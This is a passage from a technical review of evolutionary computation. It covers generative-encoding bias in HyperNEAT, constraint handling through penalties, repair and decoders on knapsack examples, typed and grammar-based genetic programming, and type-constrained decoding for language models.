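FT-NEAT used a much lower mutation rate per link than HyperNEAT, which might have explained the gains. To test this, Clune lowered HyperNEAT's rate to match at the switch point, but HyperNEAT's performance did not improve significantly.

He compared the networks before and after the switch and found that the overall pattern survived in every case. Often only a few weights had changed noticeably, and in one run the only visible change was a single strong new link. HyperNEAT on its own also made exceptions to the pattern, but these were regular too, affecting a whole column, a row, or all the links of one node, and rarely a single link. HybrID's gains are thus a rough measure of how much the pull toward regularity had reduced performance. For the robot with eight faulty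 joints, HyperNEAT could in principle express better networks than it found, and 500 generations of small independent changes were enough to reach some of them.

The designer of a HybrID system has to guess when to switch encodings. *Data from: Improving HybrID* (2018) describes two versions that avoid this guess. One switches when fitness stops improving. The other never switches. It evolves the generative pattern together with a directly encoded offset for each value, so the regular part and the exceptions can develop at the same time. Each version outperformed the original HybrID, but on different types of problem.

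### Patterns that the encoding does not favour

A bias toward regularity may not help with other kinds of structure. Clune tested for modularity, the division of a network into groups of nodes with many links inside each group and few between them. His problem used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side. Half of the sixteen possible patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report, for example, whether both sides contained an object. An engineer would process the two sides separately, then combine the answers. A network built that way uses at most 69 of the 121 possible links.

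The best HyperNEAT networks typically kept at least 94 per cent of their links and performed poorly. Clune then disabled every link between the two sides except those in the final layer. Results improved in every version of the task except the one where the network had to detect an object on either side, and there the disadvantage disappeared in longer runs. He also tried a milder remedy, widening the range of CPPN outputs that count as zero. This removed about as many links, but the wrong ones, and performance barely changed. HyperNEAT did quickly find a modular network on a simplified version of the problem. On the full version, disabling links by rule produced better results than relying on the encoding's own tendencies, even though it ruled out networks that HyperNEAT could otherwise have used.

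A similar contrast appears in a study of ES-HyperNEAT, an extension that also lets the CPPN determine where the large network's nodes go. *Breaking the Central Bias* (Claret, Gygax and colleagues, 2026) applied it to MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Earlier work had reached a mean accuracy of only 20.95 per cent over 30 runs, where guessing gives about 10 per cent and a simple linear classifier exceeds 90. When Claret and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 runs, the evolved networks used only pixels between rows 10 and 16, a band across the middle of the image. Together, the 30 networks used 169 of the 784 pixels.

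They then cut the image into 13 strips of about 60 pixels and evolved a separate network for each, using only that strip's pixels. Mean accuracy rose to 43.07 per cent when they weighted each network's vote by its measured performance, compared with 32.93 per cent for a plain average of the votes. A single network that processed all the strips in turn reached 26.03 per cent at best, so cutting up the image was not enough without separate networks. The searches ran for only 20 generations of 100 candidates.

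Claret and colleagues suspect that the networks gathered in the centre for three reasons that reinforce one another: the coordinates have their origin at the middle of the image, many of the CPPN's functions are symmetric, and once central pixels give a workable score, the score does not reward looking elsewhere. They describe this as a hypothesis they did not test directly. MNIST digits sit in the centre of their images, so a search with no geometric bias might also favour central pixels. The networks might instead have failed because the task is too irregular for a CPPN, the weakness that Clune measured. To separate these explanations, Claret and colleagues propose running plain HyperNEAT, whose nodes stay where the experimenter puts them. Elsewhere in the paper they call the central bias a limitation of the architecture and not of the search, which is a firmer claim than one dataset with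 centred digits can support.

### Steering without excluding

The effect of a bias, unlike that of a prohibition, depends on how long the search runs. In Target Weights, HyperNEAT was ahead on the more regular versions at generation 100, but FT-NEAT was ahead on most of them at generation 1,000. A bias also allows exceptions. A few directly encoded robots ran with a regular gait, and in two of the 25 gaits with one odd leg, that leg was not the last in the order.

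Because a bias leaves the disfavoured candidates within reach, a researcher can measure how much it hinders the search by continuing under another encoding, as Clune did with HybrID. *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (Tarapore and Mouret, 2015) examines bias more directly, by applying many random mutations to evolved controllers and recording how much each mutation lowers fitness and changes behaviour. It compares a direct encoding with four generative ones for a six-legged robot. The resulting distributions predicted how many generations each encoding would need to recover a gait after leg damage, which a comparison of fitness scores alone would not have revealed. Such a sample shows which outcomes an encoding makes common, but it is much less likely to include a rare exploit.

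A bias toward regular phenotypes does not rule out exploits, because it favours a regular exploit as much as a regular solution. For example, a robot that vibrates all its joints at high speed is perfectly regular, but it would soon wreck real motors. Clune guarded against this with a separate rule that ended a trial when the joints had changed direction more than 960 times. The carbon search that put every atom at the same point had found the most regular arrangement possible. A generative encoding that maps an atom's number to its position could produce that arrangement with a single constant, and would probably find it sooner than a direct encoding, which would have to move the atoms there one at a time.

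## Penalties, repair and decoders: three ways to enforce a constraint

A bias leaves every candidate possible, so it cannot enforce a limit that the answer must respect. If a lorry can carry ten tonnes, a loading plan for eleven is useless, however valuable the cargo. Such a limit is called a hard constraint, and a candidate is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint. A designer can lower the scores of candidates that break a constraint (a penalty), alter them until they comply (repair), or choose an encoding that turns every genotype into a feasible phenotype (a decoder).

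The knapsack problem is a common test for all three methods. The task is to pack items of the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the items, written as (weight, value), are A (6, 10), B (5, 9), C (5, 8) and D (4, 5). Nine of the sixteen possible packings are feasible, and the best is B and C, worth 17.

### Setting a price on violations

Suppose the score is the value of the packing minus r points for each unit of excess weight.

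| Packing | Weight | Value | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.8 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 2 | −68 |
| A, B, C | 16 | 27 | 21 | 18 | 16.2 | 9 | −33 |
| A, B | 11 | 19 | 18 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16 | 9 |
| B, C | 10 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| A, D | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

At r = 1 the search does best with an exploit, taking every item even though together they weigh twice the limit. Raising r shrinks the violation in stages, but the best feasible packing, B and C, wins only when r is above 2. The threshold is 2 because A and B together are worth 2 points more than B and C and exceed the limit by one unit. On a problem too large to list in a table, the designer has to find the threshold by trial.

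A very large r can instead trap a search that holds one candidate and exchanges one item at a time. Starting from A and D, the search can swap D for B at r = 3, raising the score from 15 to 16, and then A for C, raising it to 17. At r = 10, the overweight packing of A and B scores only 9, and every other single exchange also lowers the score, so the search stays at 15 unless it replaces both items at once.

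Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, measured both failures on the design of a welded beam with four dimensions to choose and five constraints. For an objective f that should be as low as possible, the usual penalised score is

F(x) = f(x) + Σ Rⱼ · ⟨gⱼ(x)⟩²,

where ⟨gⱼ(x)⟩ is the amount by which x violates constraint j, or zero if x satisfies it, and Rⱼ is the price of that violation. Deb rescaled the constraints so that a single R would do. With R = 1, 13 of his 50 runs never found a feasible beam in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10 per cent of the best-known design. With larger values every run found a feasible beam, but the best result was in most cases more than 50 per cent worse than the best-known design. Deb's explanation is that the first feasible beam to appear outscored everything else, and its copies took over the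 population.

The lecture slides *Constraint-Handling* use the name "death penalty" for rejecting infeasible candidates and drawing new ones. This method needs no R, but it becomes slow when feasible candidates are rare. In one of Deb's other problems, the feasible region was a thin crescent that covered 0.7 per cent of the search space, so a random draw would land in it about once in 140 attempts.

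### Deb's three rules

Deb got rid of R by never weighing the objective against the violation. His algorithm repeatedly draws two candidates and keeps one of them:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The same ranking can be written as one formula. A feasible candidate scores f(x), and an infeasible one scores f_max + Σ⟨gⱼ(x)⟩, where f_max is the objective of the worst feasible candidate in the population. An infeasible candidate's score doesn't depend on its own objective, so a good objective value can't make up for violating a constraint.

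On the crescent problem, Deb compared these rules with an older method by Powell and Skolnick, which favours feasible candidates but still uses a penalty to rank the infeasible ones. The algorithm was otherwise the same. With R = 1, the older method failed to find a feasible candidate in 11 of 50 runs. In one of these, the population gathered at an infeasible point with an objective of 0.42, whereas the best feasible value is 13.59. With Deb's rules, every run reached the feasible region, and 58 per cent ended within 1 per cent of the optimum.

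The rules account for only part of Deb's success. His best version also stored each variable as a real number and used niching, in which two feasible candidates compete only if they lie close together, so that different designs can survive. On the welded beam, this version, with mutation and a longer search, brought all 50 runs within 0.1 per cent of the best-known cost. With the same rules and niching but variables stored as bits, the best run ended about 60 per cent above that cost. Bits had also done badly on the crescent, where only two runs in 50 came within 1 per cent. Deb blames the poor results mainly on a lack of diversity. On the crescent, the feasible candidates stored as bits lay closer together than those stored as real numbers, so recombination had less variation to draw on.

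### Repairing a candidate

A repair operator removes items from an overweight packing until the rest fit. *A Novel Genetic Algorithm using Helper Objectives for the 0-1 Knapsack Problem* (2014) gives the simplest form of this loop, which removes one item at a time while the packing is infeasible. The rule for choosing which item to remove determines the result. A common rule removes the item with the least value per unit of weight, which in the example gives the order D (1.25), C (1.60), A (1.67), B (1.80). Starting from all four items, the loop removes D, C and A and leaves B, worth only 9.

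Many repair operators therefore add a second pass that puts back items that still fit, starting with the best ratio. A does not fit beside B, but C does, and B and C together are the optimum. With both passes, five of the seven overweight packings turn into B and C, and the other two turn into A and D. Repair also frees the search that was stuck at A and D, because adding B makes that packing overweight and repair then converts it to B and C.

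*A Theoretical Assessment of Solution Quality in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014) cites experiments in which repair worked better than penalties on knapsack problems. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because repair functions often improve a candidate as well as making it feasible, as *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) points out. The improvement step may therefore explain repair's advantage. Repair without improvement can be weak. *A Theoretical Assessment* proves that an algorithm that repairs by removing items at random cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, however small, on every knapsack problem.

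Deb left open how his rules would perform on problems with discrete variables. *Estimation of Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Chong and Yao, 2025) compares two algorithms for one such problem, the knapsack problem, one with feasibility rules and one with greedy repair. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on each algorithm's hitting time, the expected number of generations before the optimum first appears. Neither algorithm was consistently faster.

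Greedy repair can do worse than feasibility rules. If the limit is again 10, item X has weight 1 and value 2, and item Y has weight 10 and value 10, the best packing is Y alone. When the search starts with both items, greedy repair always removes Y because X has the better ratio, and the search must then remove X and add Y in the same step to reach the optimum. Under feasibility rules, the search is as likely to drop X as Y, so it has an even chance of reaching the optimum at once.

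### Encodings that produce only feasible candidates

In a decoder-based search, the genotype is a set of instructions for building a feasible solution. For the knapsack, it can be an order in which to consider the items. The decoder goes through the items in that order, packs each one that fits and skips the rest. This procedure is called first-fit. Any order that begins B, C gives the optimum, and no order can give an overweight sack.

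The 24 possible orders do not produce the packings equally often. Eight lead to A and D, six to B and C, five to B and D, and five to C and D. The inferior packing A and D is the most common because A is so heavy that once it is in, only D still fits, whatever the items are worth. *Empirical Analysis of Locality, Heritability and Heuristic Bias in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Raidl and Gottlieb, 2004) describes the same unintended bias in an example with three items.

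A designer might try to improve the decoder by always packing the most valuable item first. The decoder then starts with A, only D fits beside it, and every genotype gives 15. An overweight load would show in the output, but this loss of 2 points does not, because the sack is legal and full.

Recombining two valid orders can produce an invalid one. If a child takes its first two places from B, C, A, D and its last two from D, A, C, B, it gets B, C, C, B, which omits A and D. Bean (1994) solved this with random keys, which store an order as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each item. The decoder sorts the items by their numbers, so keys of 0.71, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.90 for A, B, C and D give the order B, C, A, D. Any mixture of two lists of keys is another list of keys, so every child decodes to a valid order.

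The most widely used descendant is the biased random-key genetic algorithm. *Biased Random-Key Genetic Algorithms* (2023), a review, lists uses in packing, scheduling, vehicle routing and the placement of virtual machines in data centres. Each generation copies a small elite unchanged, adds a few new random lists, and fills the remaining places by recombination (Londe, Pessoa and colleagues, *Random-key genetic algorithms*, 2025). One parent always comes from the elite, and a child inherits each key from that parent with a probability above one half. These steps do not depend on the problem being solved, so a programmer can write the solver once and supply a new decoder for each problem, as *A random-key GRASP for combinatorial optimization* (2024) notes. The decoder therefore contains all the knowledge of the constraints. The grammars that limit which programs can evolve are decoders in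 this sense too.

Random keys alone do not ensure feasibility. *A Non-Dominated Sorting Based Customized Random-Key Genetic Algorithm* (2020) applies them to the travelling thief problem, in which a thief visits a series of cities, picks up items and slows down as the load grows. Its decoder can produce an overweight load, so a repair step discards the items from the first city visited, then from the next, until the load is within the weight limit. This order favours carrying weight late in the journey. The algorithm also resets the keys of discarded items so that offspring do not inherit the overweight selection.

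For continuous variables Koziel and Michalewicz, in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*, decode a point in an n-dimensional cube into a point in the feasible region. The idea is simplest for a convex region, where the straight line between any two feasible points stays feasible. Choose a feasible reference point r. For a point y in the cube, whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, let t be the size of its largest coordinate, u the direction of y, and L(u) the distance from r to the edge of the feasible region in that direction. Then

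x = r + t · L(u) · u.

The centre of the cube gives r, its surface gives the edge of the feasible region, and every point between them is feasible.

If the feasible region has gaps, the line from r may leave and re-enter it, so the mapping has to join the feasible stretches end to end. Suppose a variable may lie between 1 and 2 or between 5 and 6. A gene running from 0 to 1 covers the lower stretch in its first half and the upper stretch in its second, so a small step from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the variable from 1.98 to 5.02. The decoder removes the infeasible gap but loses locality. The layout of the stretches also depends on where r lies, and a later paper, *A Decoder-based Evolutionary Algorithm*, lets that point move during the search.

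### Five encodings of one problem

Raidl and Gottlieb measured how much locality and bias matter when every encoding returns legal answers. They tested the encodings on 20 instances of the multidimensional knapsack problem, in which each item consumes several limited resources. The instances had 100 to 2,500 items and 5 to 100 resource limits. The researchers ran each encoding in the same evolutionary algorithm, 30 times per instance, with a million candidates per run.

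Three of the encodings were decoded by first-fit packing. One stored an order directly, one stored random keys, and one, the ordinal encoding, stored positions in a shrinking list. The ordinal genotype (3, 1, 2, 1) is decoded by taking the third item of the list 1, 2, 3, 4, then the first of those left, then the second of those left, then the last item, which gives 3, 1, 4, 2. Changing the leading 3 to 1 gives 1, 2, 4, 3, which differs in three of the four places. The weight-biased encoding multiplied each item's value by a stored number close to 1 and ran a good greedy method on the distorted values. The direct encoding stored one bit per item and used repair, refilling and a carefully built starting population.

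Raidl and Gottlieb scored each result by its gap, the percentage by which it fell short of an upper bound. The bound is the best possible value if the solver can pack fractions of items, so even an optimal solution can have a gap. On the smallest instance, four of the five encodings found the known optimum in every run, yet their gap was still 0.425 per cent.

| Encoding | Average final gap (%) | Gap of random starting candidates (%) | Items changed by an effective mutation |
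|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with repair | 0.329 | 1.07 | 2.46 |
| Weight-biased | 0.493 | 3.00 | 4.35 |
| Order | 0.605 | 16.86 | 5.31 |
| Random keys | 0.631 | 16.86 | 4.66 |
| Ordinal | 1.597 | 16.86 | 27.83 |

The last two columns come from a single instance with 250 items, and the final column leaves out mutations that changed nothing. Random search with first-fit packing averaged a gap of 6.353 per cent.

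The order and ordinal encodings can be compared cleanly because each order has exactly one ordinal genotype, both encodings use the same decoder, and their random candidates are equally good. But the ordinal encoding's final gap was more than twice as large. Its effective mutations each changed about 11 per cent of the items. Its recombination was also less faithful than that of the other encodings, with a child of two very different parents differing from both on about 28 of the 250 items. Gottlieb and Raidl had earlier concluded, in *Characterizing Locality in Decoder-Based EAs*, that strong locality is necessary for high performance.

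Bias explains much of the lead of the two best encodings, which started with far better candidates. In the direct encoding, most of that head start came from the starting population. When that population was random bits instead, repair and refilling brought the average gap only to 14.77 per cent, against 16.86 for first-fit, on an instance whose limits admitted about half the items. Where the limits admitted about a quarter, more repair was needed, and the gaps were 13.12 and 26.21 per cent. The direct encoding's win is therefore weak evidence for the value of repair alone.

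The weight-biased decoder's bias is helpful but can also confine the search. After a thousand successive mutations, its packings differed from the starting one by about 35 items, while those of the order and ordinal encodings differed by nearly 125, the distance expected between two random packings. Raidl and Gottlieb note that if the stored numbers vary too little, the search gets trapped near the greedy solution. On the largest instance, the weight-biased encoding's gap was 0.867 per cent, against 0.052 per cent for the direct encoding.

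The comparison did not include a plain penalty method. Raidl and Gottlieb mention a study by Bruhn and Geyer-Schulz in which a penalty-based algorithm performed worse than one that built its packings with a grammar. They attribute this to the set-up of the penalty-based algorithm, which started from nearly empty sacks and used a mutation that could exchange items but not add them.

### Matching the method to the constraint

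Penalties and Deb's rules require the least knowledge, because the designer needs only a way to measure how far a candidate breaks the constraint, such as a program that calculates the stress in a beam. Repair requires knowing which changes will reduce the violation, and *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) warns that this can be as difficult as the original problem. An overfull sack is easy to repair by removing items, but moving one examination in a crowded timetable may create two new clashes.

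A penalty also suits a negotiable limit. In the example, the search with r = 1.8 returns A and B, so the designer learns that one more unit of capacity would be worth 2 points, which a decoder would not have revealed.

Decoders and repair work best when the designer knows that the optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible region. In a packing problem where every item has positive value, the best packing must be on this boundary, where no more items fit. The first-fit decoder produces only these packings, which reduces the candidates in the example from sixteen to four. If packing each item costs 9, however, the best choice becomes A alone, with a net value of 1. The decoder still adds items until no more fit, and all four of its packings lose money.

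Designers can be wrong about where the optimum lies. One of Deb's test problems had 38 constraints, and its published best solution was not on the boundary of any of them. His search found a solution about 0.5 per cent better on the boundary of five. Deb's rules allowed solutions both in the interior and on the boundary, but a method confined to the interior would have missed this one.

Decoders suit equality constraints, which demand an exact value, because almost none of the search space is feasible and a search is unlikely to reach it by chance. Deb had to relax his equality constraints to a tolerance of 0.001. Even then, on a problem with three of them, the best version of his method came within 1 per cent of the optimum in only 19 of 50 runs. If a designer can solve the equation, the encoding can enforce the constraint. For example, if two quantities must add up to 10, the genotype can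 store one and the decoder can calculate the other.

The upper bound that Raidl and Gottlieb used can also help detect silent exclusion, because it does not depend on the encoding. In the four-item example, allowing fractions of items gives a bound of 17.33, from B and five-sixths of A. The optimum of 17 is 1.9 per cent below the bound. The decoder that always starts with A is 13.5 per cent below, a gap large enough to make a designer look for the cause. On the largest benchmark instance, the direct encoding's gap means that any better solutions it excluded or failed to find could have improved the result by at most about 0.05 per cent.

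## Grammars and types that limit which programs can evolve

A computer program must satisfy many more rules before it will run than a sack with a weight limit. It must close every bracket and define every name it uses, and in many languages it must not add a number to a word. Nearly all random strings of symbols break some rule. Researchers who evolve programs therefore rely heavily on encodings that can express only legal programs. Some of these encodings closely resemble the decoders in the previous section.

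### Why early systems let every function accept every value

Genetic programming evolves programs stored as trees. The expression x + (1 × x) is a tree with + at the top, x on one branch, and × with its inputs, 1 and x, on the other. Recombination swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one. John Koza, who popularised the method in the early 1990s, used Lisp, whose nested lists translate directly into trees.

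Random swaps can put any branch under any function. Koza's remedy was closure, which requires every function to accept any value that a function or input can return. Division has to accept a zero divisor, for example, so the usual version returns 1 in that case. A comparison has to return a number, such as 1 for true and 0 for false, in case it ends up inside a sum.

Closure lets every candidate run, but some programs then work only by convention. If division by zero is defined to return 1, a search can use x ÷ 0 to produce 1, and the resulting program breaks under ordinary arithmetic. Closure also fills the search space with combinations that nobody would write. Suppose a small language has the inputs x and 1 and three functions: one adds two numbers, one tests whether the first of two numbers is less than the second, and one takes a condition and two numbers and returns the first number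 if the condition holds and the second otherwise. Under closure there are 6,482 trees of up to three levels, but only 182 of them return a number and use every value as intended. With up to four levels there are about 272 billion trees, of which about 1.2 million, or roughly one in 222,000, do both.

### Giving every value a type

Strongly typed genetic programming searches only trees in which every function receives arguments of the right type. Montana's *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming* (1994), a technical report that he later replaced with a journal article, assigns a type to every input, function argument and return value. The system builds random trees from the top down, choosing at each place only among items of the type that the function above needs. Recombination swaps two branches only if their types match.

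Strict types can force a designer to supply many copies of the same function, such as one adder for numbers and another for each size of vector. Montana solved this with generic functions, whose types the system fixes when it places them in a tree. He also avoided protected operations, which return a made-up value when a calculation fails. If a program tries to invert a matrix that has no inverse, the system traps and reports the error, so the search cannot build on a false result.

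In the small language, types forbid x + (x < 1), which under closure adds 1 to x whenever x is below 1. The typed language can still compute the same function by testing whether x is below 1 and returning x + 1 or x accordingly, but that takes eight nodes instead of five. A search is less likely to assemble the longer program by chance.

The benefit of types can outweigh this drawback. In *Strongly typed genetic programming in evolving cooperation strategies*, Haynes, Wainwright and colleagues evolved programs for predators that had to cooperate to catch their prey. The typed programs performed significantly better than untyped ones and were easier to understand. They were also competitive with hand-designed greedy strategies, even though the predators did not sense or signal to one another.

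### Writing the search space as a grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. *Grammatically-based Genetic Programming* (Whigham, 1995) used such a grammar to build the first population and to direct recombination and mutation. Each program's genotype is the tree of rule choices that produced it, and two parents exchange only branches that start from the same symbol.

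A grammar with one symbol for numbers and another for conditions has the same effect as simple types. It can also fix the shape of the whole program, for example by requiring the program to begin with a test of a particular input. Whigham valued this because it puts the designer's assumptions in a form that anyone can read and change.

### Grammatical evolution by hand

Ryan, Collins and O'Neill (1998), in *Grammatical Evolution*, kept the grammar but replaced the tree with a list of numbers. Suppose an expression e may be

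- rule 0: e + e
- rule 1: e * e
- rule 2: x
- rule 3: 1

The decoder starts with e and reads the list from left to right. Each number picks the rule for the leftmost e still in the expression, by its remainder on division by 4. For the list 4, 6, 3:

1. 4 leaves remainder 0, so e becomes e + e.
2. 6 leaves remainder 2, so the first e becomes x, giving x + e.
3. 3 leaves remainder 3, so the last e becomes 1, giving x + 1.

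Every number in the list picks some grammar rule, so the search can change the list in any way without producing an illegal expression. O'Neill and Ryan (2001), in *Grammatical Evolution*, note that switching to another programming language requires only a new grammar, much as random keys require only a new decoder for each problem.

If the list runs out while an e remains, the decoder goes back to the beginning and reads the numbers again, which O'Neill and Ryan call wrapping. Some lists still never produce a complete program. For example, each pass through 4, 6, 4 adds two places to fill and fills only one. They give such candidates the lowest possible score.

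The way the rules are written also changes how likely random lists are to produce each program. With the four rules above, half of all random lists decode to a bare x or 1, because the first number has an even chance of picking rule 2 or 3. If the designer adds subtraction and division as rules 4 and 5, four of the six rules enlarge the expression, and half of all random lists would never finish, however long they were. A designer can avoid this by using one rule for "an operation on two expressions" and a separate symbol for choosing the operation. Both grammars allow the same expressions, but with the second, almost every random list would finish if it were long enough.

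### Small changes with large effects

Changing the 4 in 4, 6, 3 to 5 gives x * 1. Changing it to 6 gives x alone and leaves the other two numbers unused. These are all the results that one change of rule can produce:

| Number changed | New rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | x * 1 |
| First | 2 | x |
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 1 + 1 |
| Second | 0 or 1 | never finishes |
| Third | 2 | x + x |
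| Third | 0 or 1 | never finishes |

Three of the nine changes replace one symbol, two discard most of the program and four produce nothing usable. O'Neill and Ryan store each number in eight bits, six of which do not affect the remainder, so 18 of this genotype's 24 possible bit-flips leave the expression unchanged. Of the other six, three replace one symbol, one discards most of the program and two produce nothing usable. O'Neill and Ryan consider the silent changes an advantage because they let a population keep varied genotypes without losing good programs.

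When a grammar has several kinds of symbol, changing one number may change what every later number means. A number that picked an operation may now have to pick a variable. The same thing happens in recombination, because the meaning of the second half of one parent's list depends on the first half of the other's.

In *On the Locality of Grammatical Evolution*, Rothlauf and Oetzel (2006) compared distances between genotypes with distances between the programs they decode to. Many neighbouring genotypes did not decode to neighbouring programs. A simple mutation-based search also performed worse with this encoding than with the trees of standard genetic programming.

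O'Neill and Ryan's own comparison with genetic programming, over 100 runs on each of three problems, had favored grammatical evolution more. Grammatical evolution was ahead from about the tenth generation in finding the formula for an integral, but behind in finding a formula to fit a set of points. The third problem was to guide a simulated ant to 89 pieces of food on a grid. Genetic programming had a slight lead over the first 30 generations when its score included program length, but fell behind when O'Neill and Ryan removed length because they thought it unfair for the score to use prior knowledge of how long the solution should be. Their claim that grammatical evolution won on two of the three problems depends on that decision.

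Later work is more critical of grammatical evolution. In *Examining the "Best of Both Worlds" of Grammatical Evolution*, Whigham, Dick and colleagues (2015) tested three grammar-based searches on problems from earlier research on the method. The pure form of grammatical evolution performed much like random search, unlike Whigham's tree-based method. If random search does as well as evolution, a success is mostly due to the grammar, which made good programs common enough to find by chance. Dick and Whigham (2022) found that the tree-based method also depends less on the design of the grammar than either grammatical evolution or random search does.

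### When the grammar holds part of the answer

A standard test in genetic programming is the 6-multiplexer, a circuit with two address inputs and four data inputs. The address, read as a number from 0 to 3, selects the data input that the circuit must copy to its output. In another paper, Whigham (1995) used this problem to show that a suitable grammar helps the search, and that each further restriction of the right kind makes the problem easier. The system also adjusted the grammar during the run, making some legal programs more likely without forbidding any.

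A grammar can restrict the search so much that random sampling finds a solution without evolution. Six on/off inputs allow 2⁶⁴ different functions, about 18 billion billion, and only one of them is the multiplexer. A grammar could instead permit only programs that test an address input and then either test another or return a data input. With three tests, one at the start and one on each of its two branches, there are 2³ ways to choose the addresses and 4⁴ ways to choose the data inputs, which gives 2,048 programs. Two of them are correct, so random sampling would take about a thousand attempts on average to find one.

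The designer of that grammar already knew that the address inputs select among the data inputs. Using this knowledge is fine, and O'Neill and Ryan recommend it. For users who have no idea what form the solution will take, they suggest including a larger part of the programming language, or all of it. But success with the narrow grammar is evidence about the grammar more than about the search, so a fair comparison has to give the rival method the same grammar or the same amount of information. Random search is the simplest control, and it would immediately show how much the multiplexer grammar helps. A mistaken designer can also exclude the answer, as a grammar with room for only two tests excludes the multiplexer.

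### What a legal program can still get wrong

Grammars and types restrict the form of a program, but a program that satisfies them can still compute the wrong function. Suppose the tests for a squaring function require 1 for the input 1, 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. A program that returns 1 if x is below 2, 4 if x is below 3, and 9 otherwise uses every value according to its type and passes all three tests, but it returns 9 for an input of 10 instead of 100.

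A limit on program size removes some of these lookup tables. Such a table needs nineteen conditions to store separate answers to twenty tests, so a grammar that allows at most ten conditions rules it out. The limit also excludes every program that actually solves the problem but has more than ten conditions, and it still allows a table that stores answers to half the tests and returns a guess for the rest.

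Evolved programs can also fit the tests with a wrong formula, without storing the answers. When Ryan and colleagues searched for x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, unsuccessful runs tended to settle on sines or exponentials, which have similar curves over the tested inputs. At x = 10 the true value is 11,110, whereas eˣ is about 22,000 and a sine never exceeds 1. Leaving both functions out of the grammar would have removed these false solutions, but it would also have made the grammar useless for any problem whose answer contains a sine. Adding a test at x = 10 would have exposed the false solutions without restricting the grammar.

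### Constraining what a language model writes

Language models now write far more code than evolutionary algorithms do, and they can work under the same restrictions. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating a probability for each token in its vocabulary and sampling one. In constrained decoding, a checker tests whether the text could still be completed legally with the sampled token added. If not, the program sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others and samples again.

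Grammar checks of this kind are becoming fast. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that works out in advance what each token requires of the parser, the component that tracks which grammar rules are still open. It then finds all the legal tokens in one pass, and generation runs at close to its unconstrained speed. The advance work must be repeated for each pairing of grammar and vocabulary, so it is worthwhile only if the pairing is used enough.

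A grammar alone prevents few compilation errors in generated code, though. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that only 6 per cent of the compilation errors in code that six language models wrote in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, were syntax errors, while the other 94 per cent were type errors. A context-free grammar cannot catch type errors, because whether a name is legal depends on declarations elsewhere in the program.

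The checker therefore tracks the variables declared so far and their types, and searches for a way to complete each expression. In one example, the variable `num` holds a number and the program has reached the unfinished call `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` needs text. Without the checker, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with a comma and a second argument, which does not compile. The checker searched for operations that lead from a number to text, found `.toString()`, and blocked the comma. The model then generated `.toString()` and finished the program correctly.

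Type constraints cut the number of programs that did not compile by an average of 74.8 per cent on 159 tasks from the HumanEval benchmark and 56.0 per cent on 384 tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Perfect syntax checking would have cut it by 9.0 and 4.8 per cent. The number of programs that passed their unit tests rose much less, by a relative average of 3.5 per cent for code written from a description and 5.0 per cent for translation from Python. It rose by 37.0 per cent when the task was to fix a program that did not compile, which the models had done badly without the constraints.

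Most of the gap between those two sets of results comes from programs that compile but are wrong. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, wrote 636 programs for HumanEval, four for each task. Under type constraints, 592 of them compiled but only about 192 passed the tests, so about two-thirds of those that compiled were incorrect. For Qwen2.5 32B, the share was 18 per cent. The models had not trained on these tests, so the failures were mistakes rather than exploits.

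When the constraint intervened, it also helped stronger models more. Of the 21 programs it made compilable for Qwen2.5 32B, 15 were correct, as were 17 of 26 for Gemma 2 27B. The same calculation from the published percentages gives about 15 of 99 for Gemma 2 2B. Blocking a token seems to help a model that has the right idea but slips on a detail. Stronger models also slip less often, so their total gain was small. On MBPP, Qwen2.5 32B went from 76.3 to 76.6 per cent.

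The experiment could not have shown the constraint making results worse, because Mündler and colleagues applied it only when an unconstrained program failed to compile. Such a program is always wrong, so a second attempt could only help. They used this fallback to make up for features missing from their checker, which does not cover all of TypeScript and requires some type annotations that the language leaves optional, so it rejects some valid programs. They did not measure how the constraint would affect the correctness of programs that already compiled. They did measure the added time. With an unoptimised checker, the median task took 39.1 per cent longer on HumanEval and 52.1 per cent longer on MBPP.

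### Whether the constraint lowers quality

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that it does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected output format stay the same, and cites other work that attributes the reported losses to changed prompts or unfair comparisons. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) argue that constrained decoding can substantially degrade meaning when the grammar is a poor match for what the model would be likely to write without it.

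Both can be right, as a small example shows. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent. Answers that begin with A turn out to be legal 1 per cent of the time, and those that begin with B 90 per cent. Without constraints, 0.6 per cent of all answers are legal and begin with A, 36 per cent are legal and begin with B, and the rest are illegal. Blocking illegal tokens as they come up makes every answer legal but doesn't change how often the model begins with A or B, so 60 per cent of the legal answers now begin with A and 40 per cent with B.

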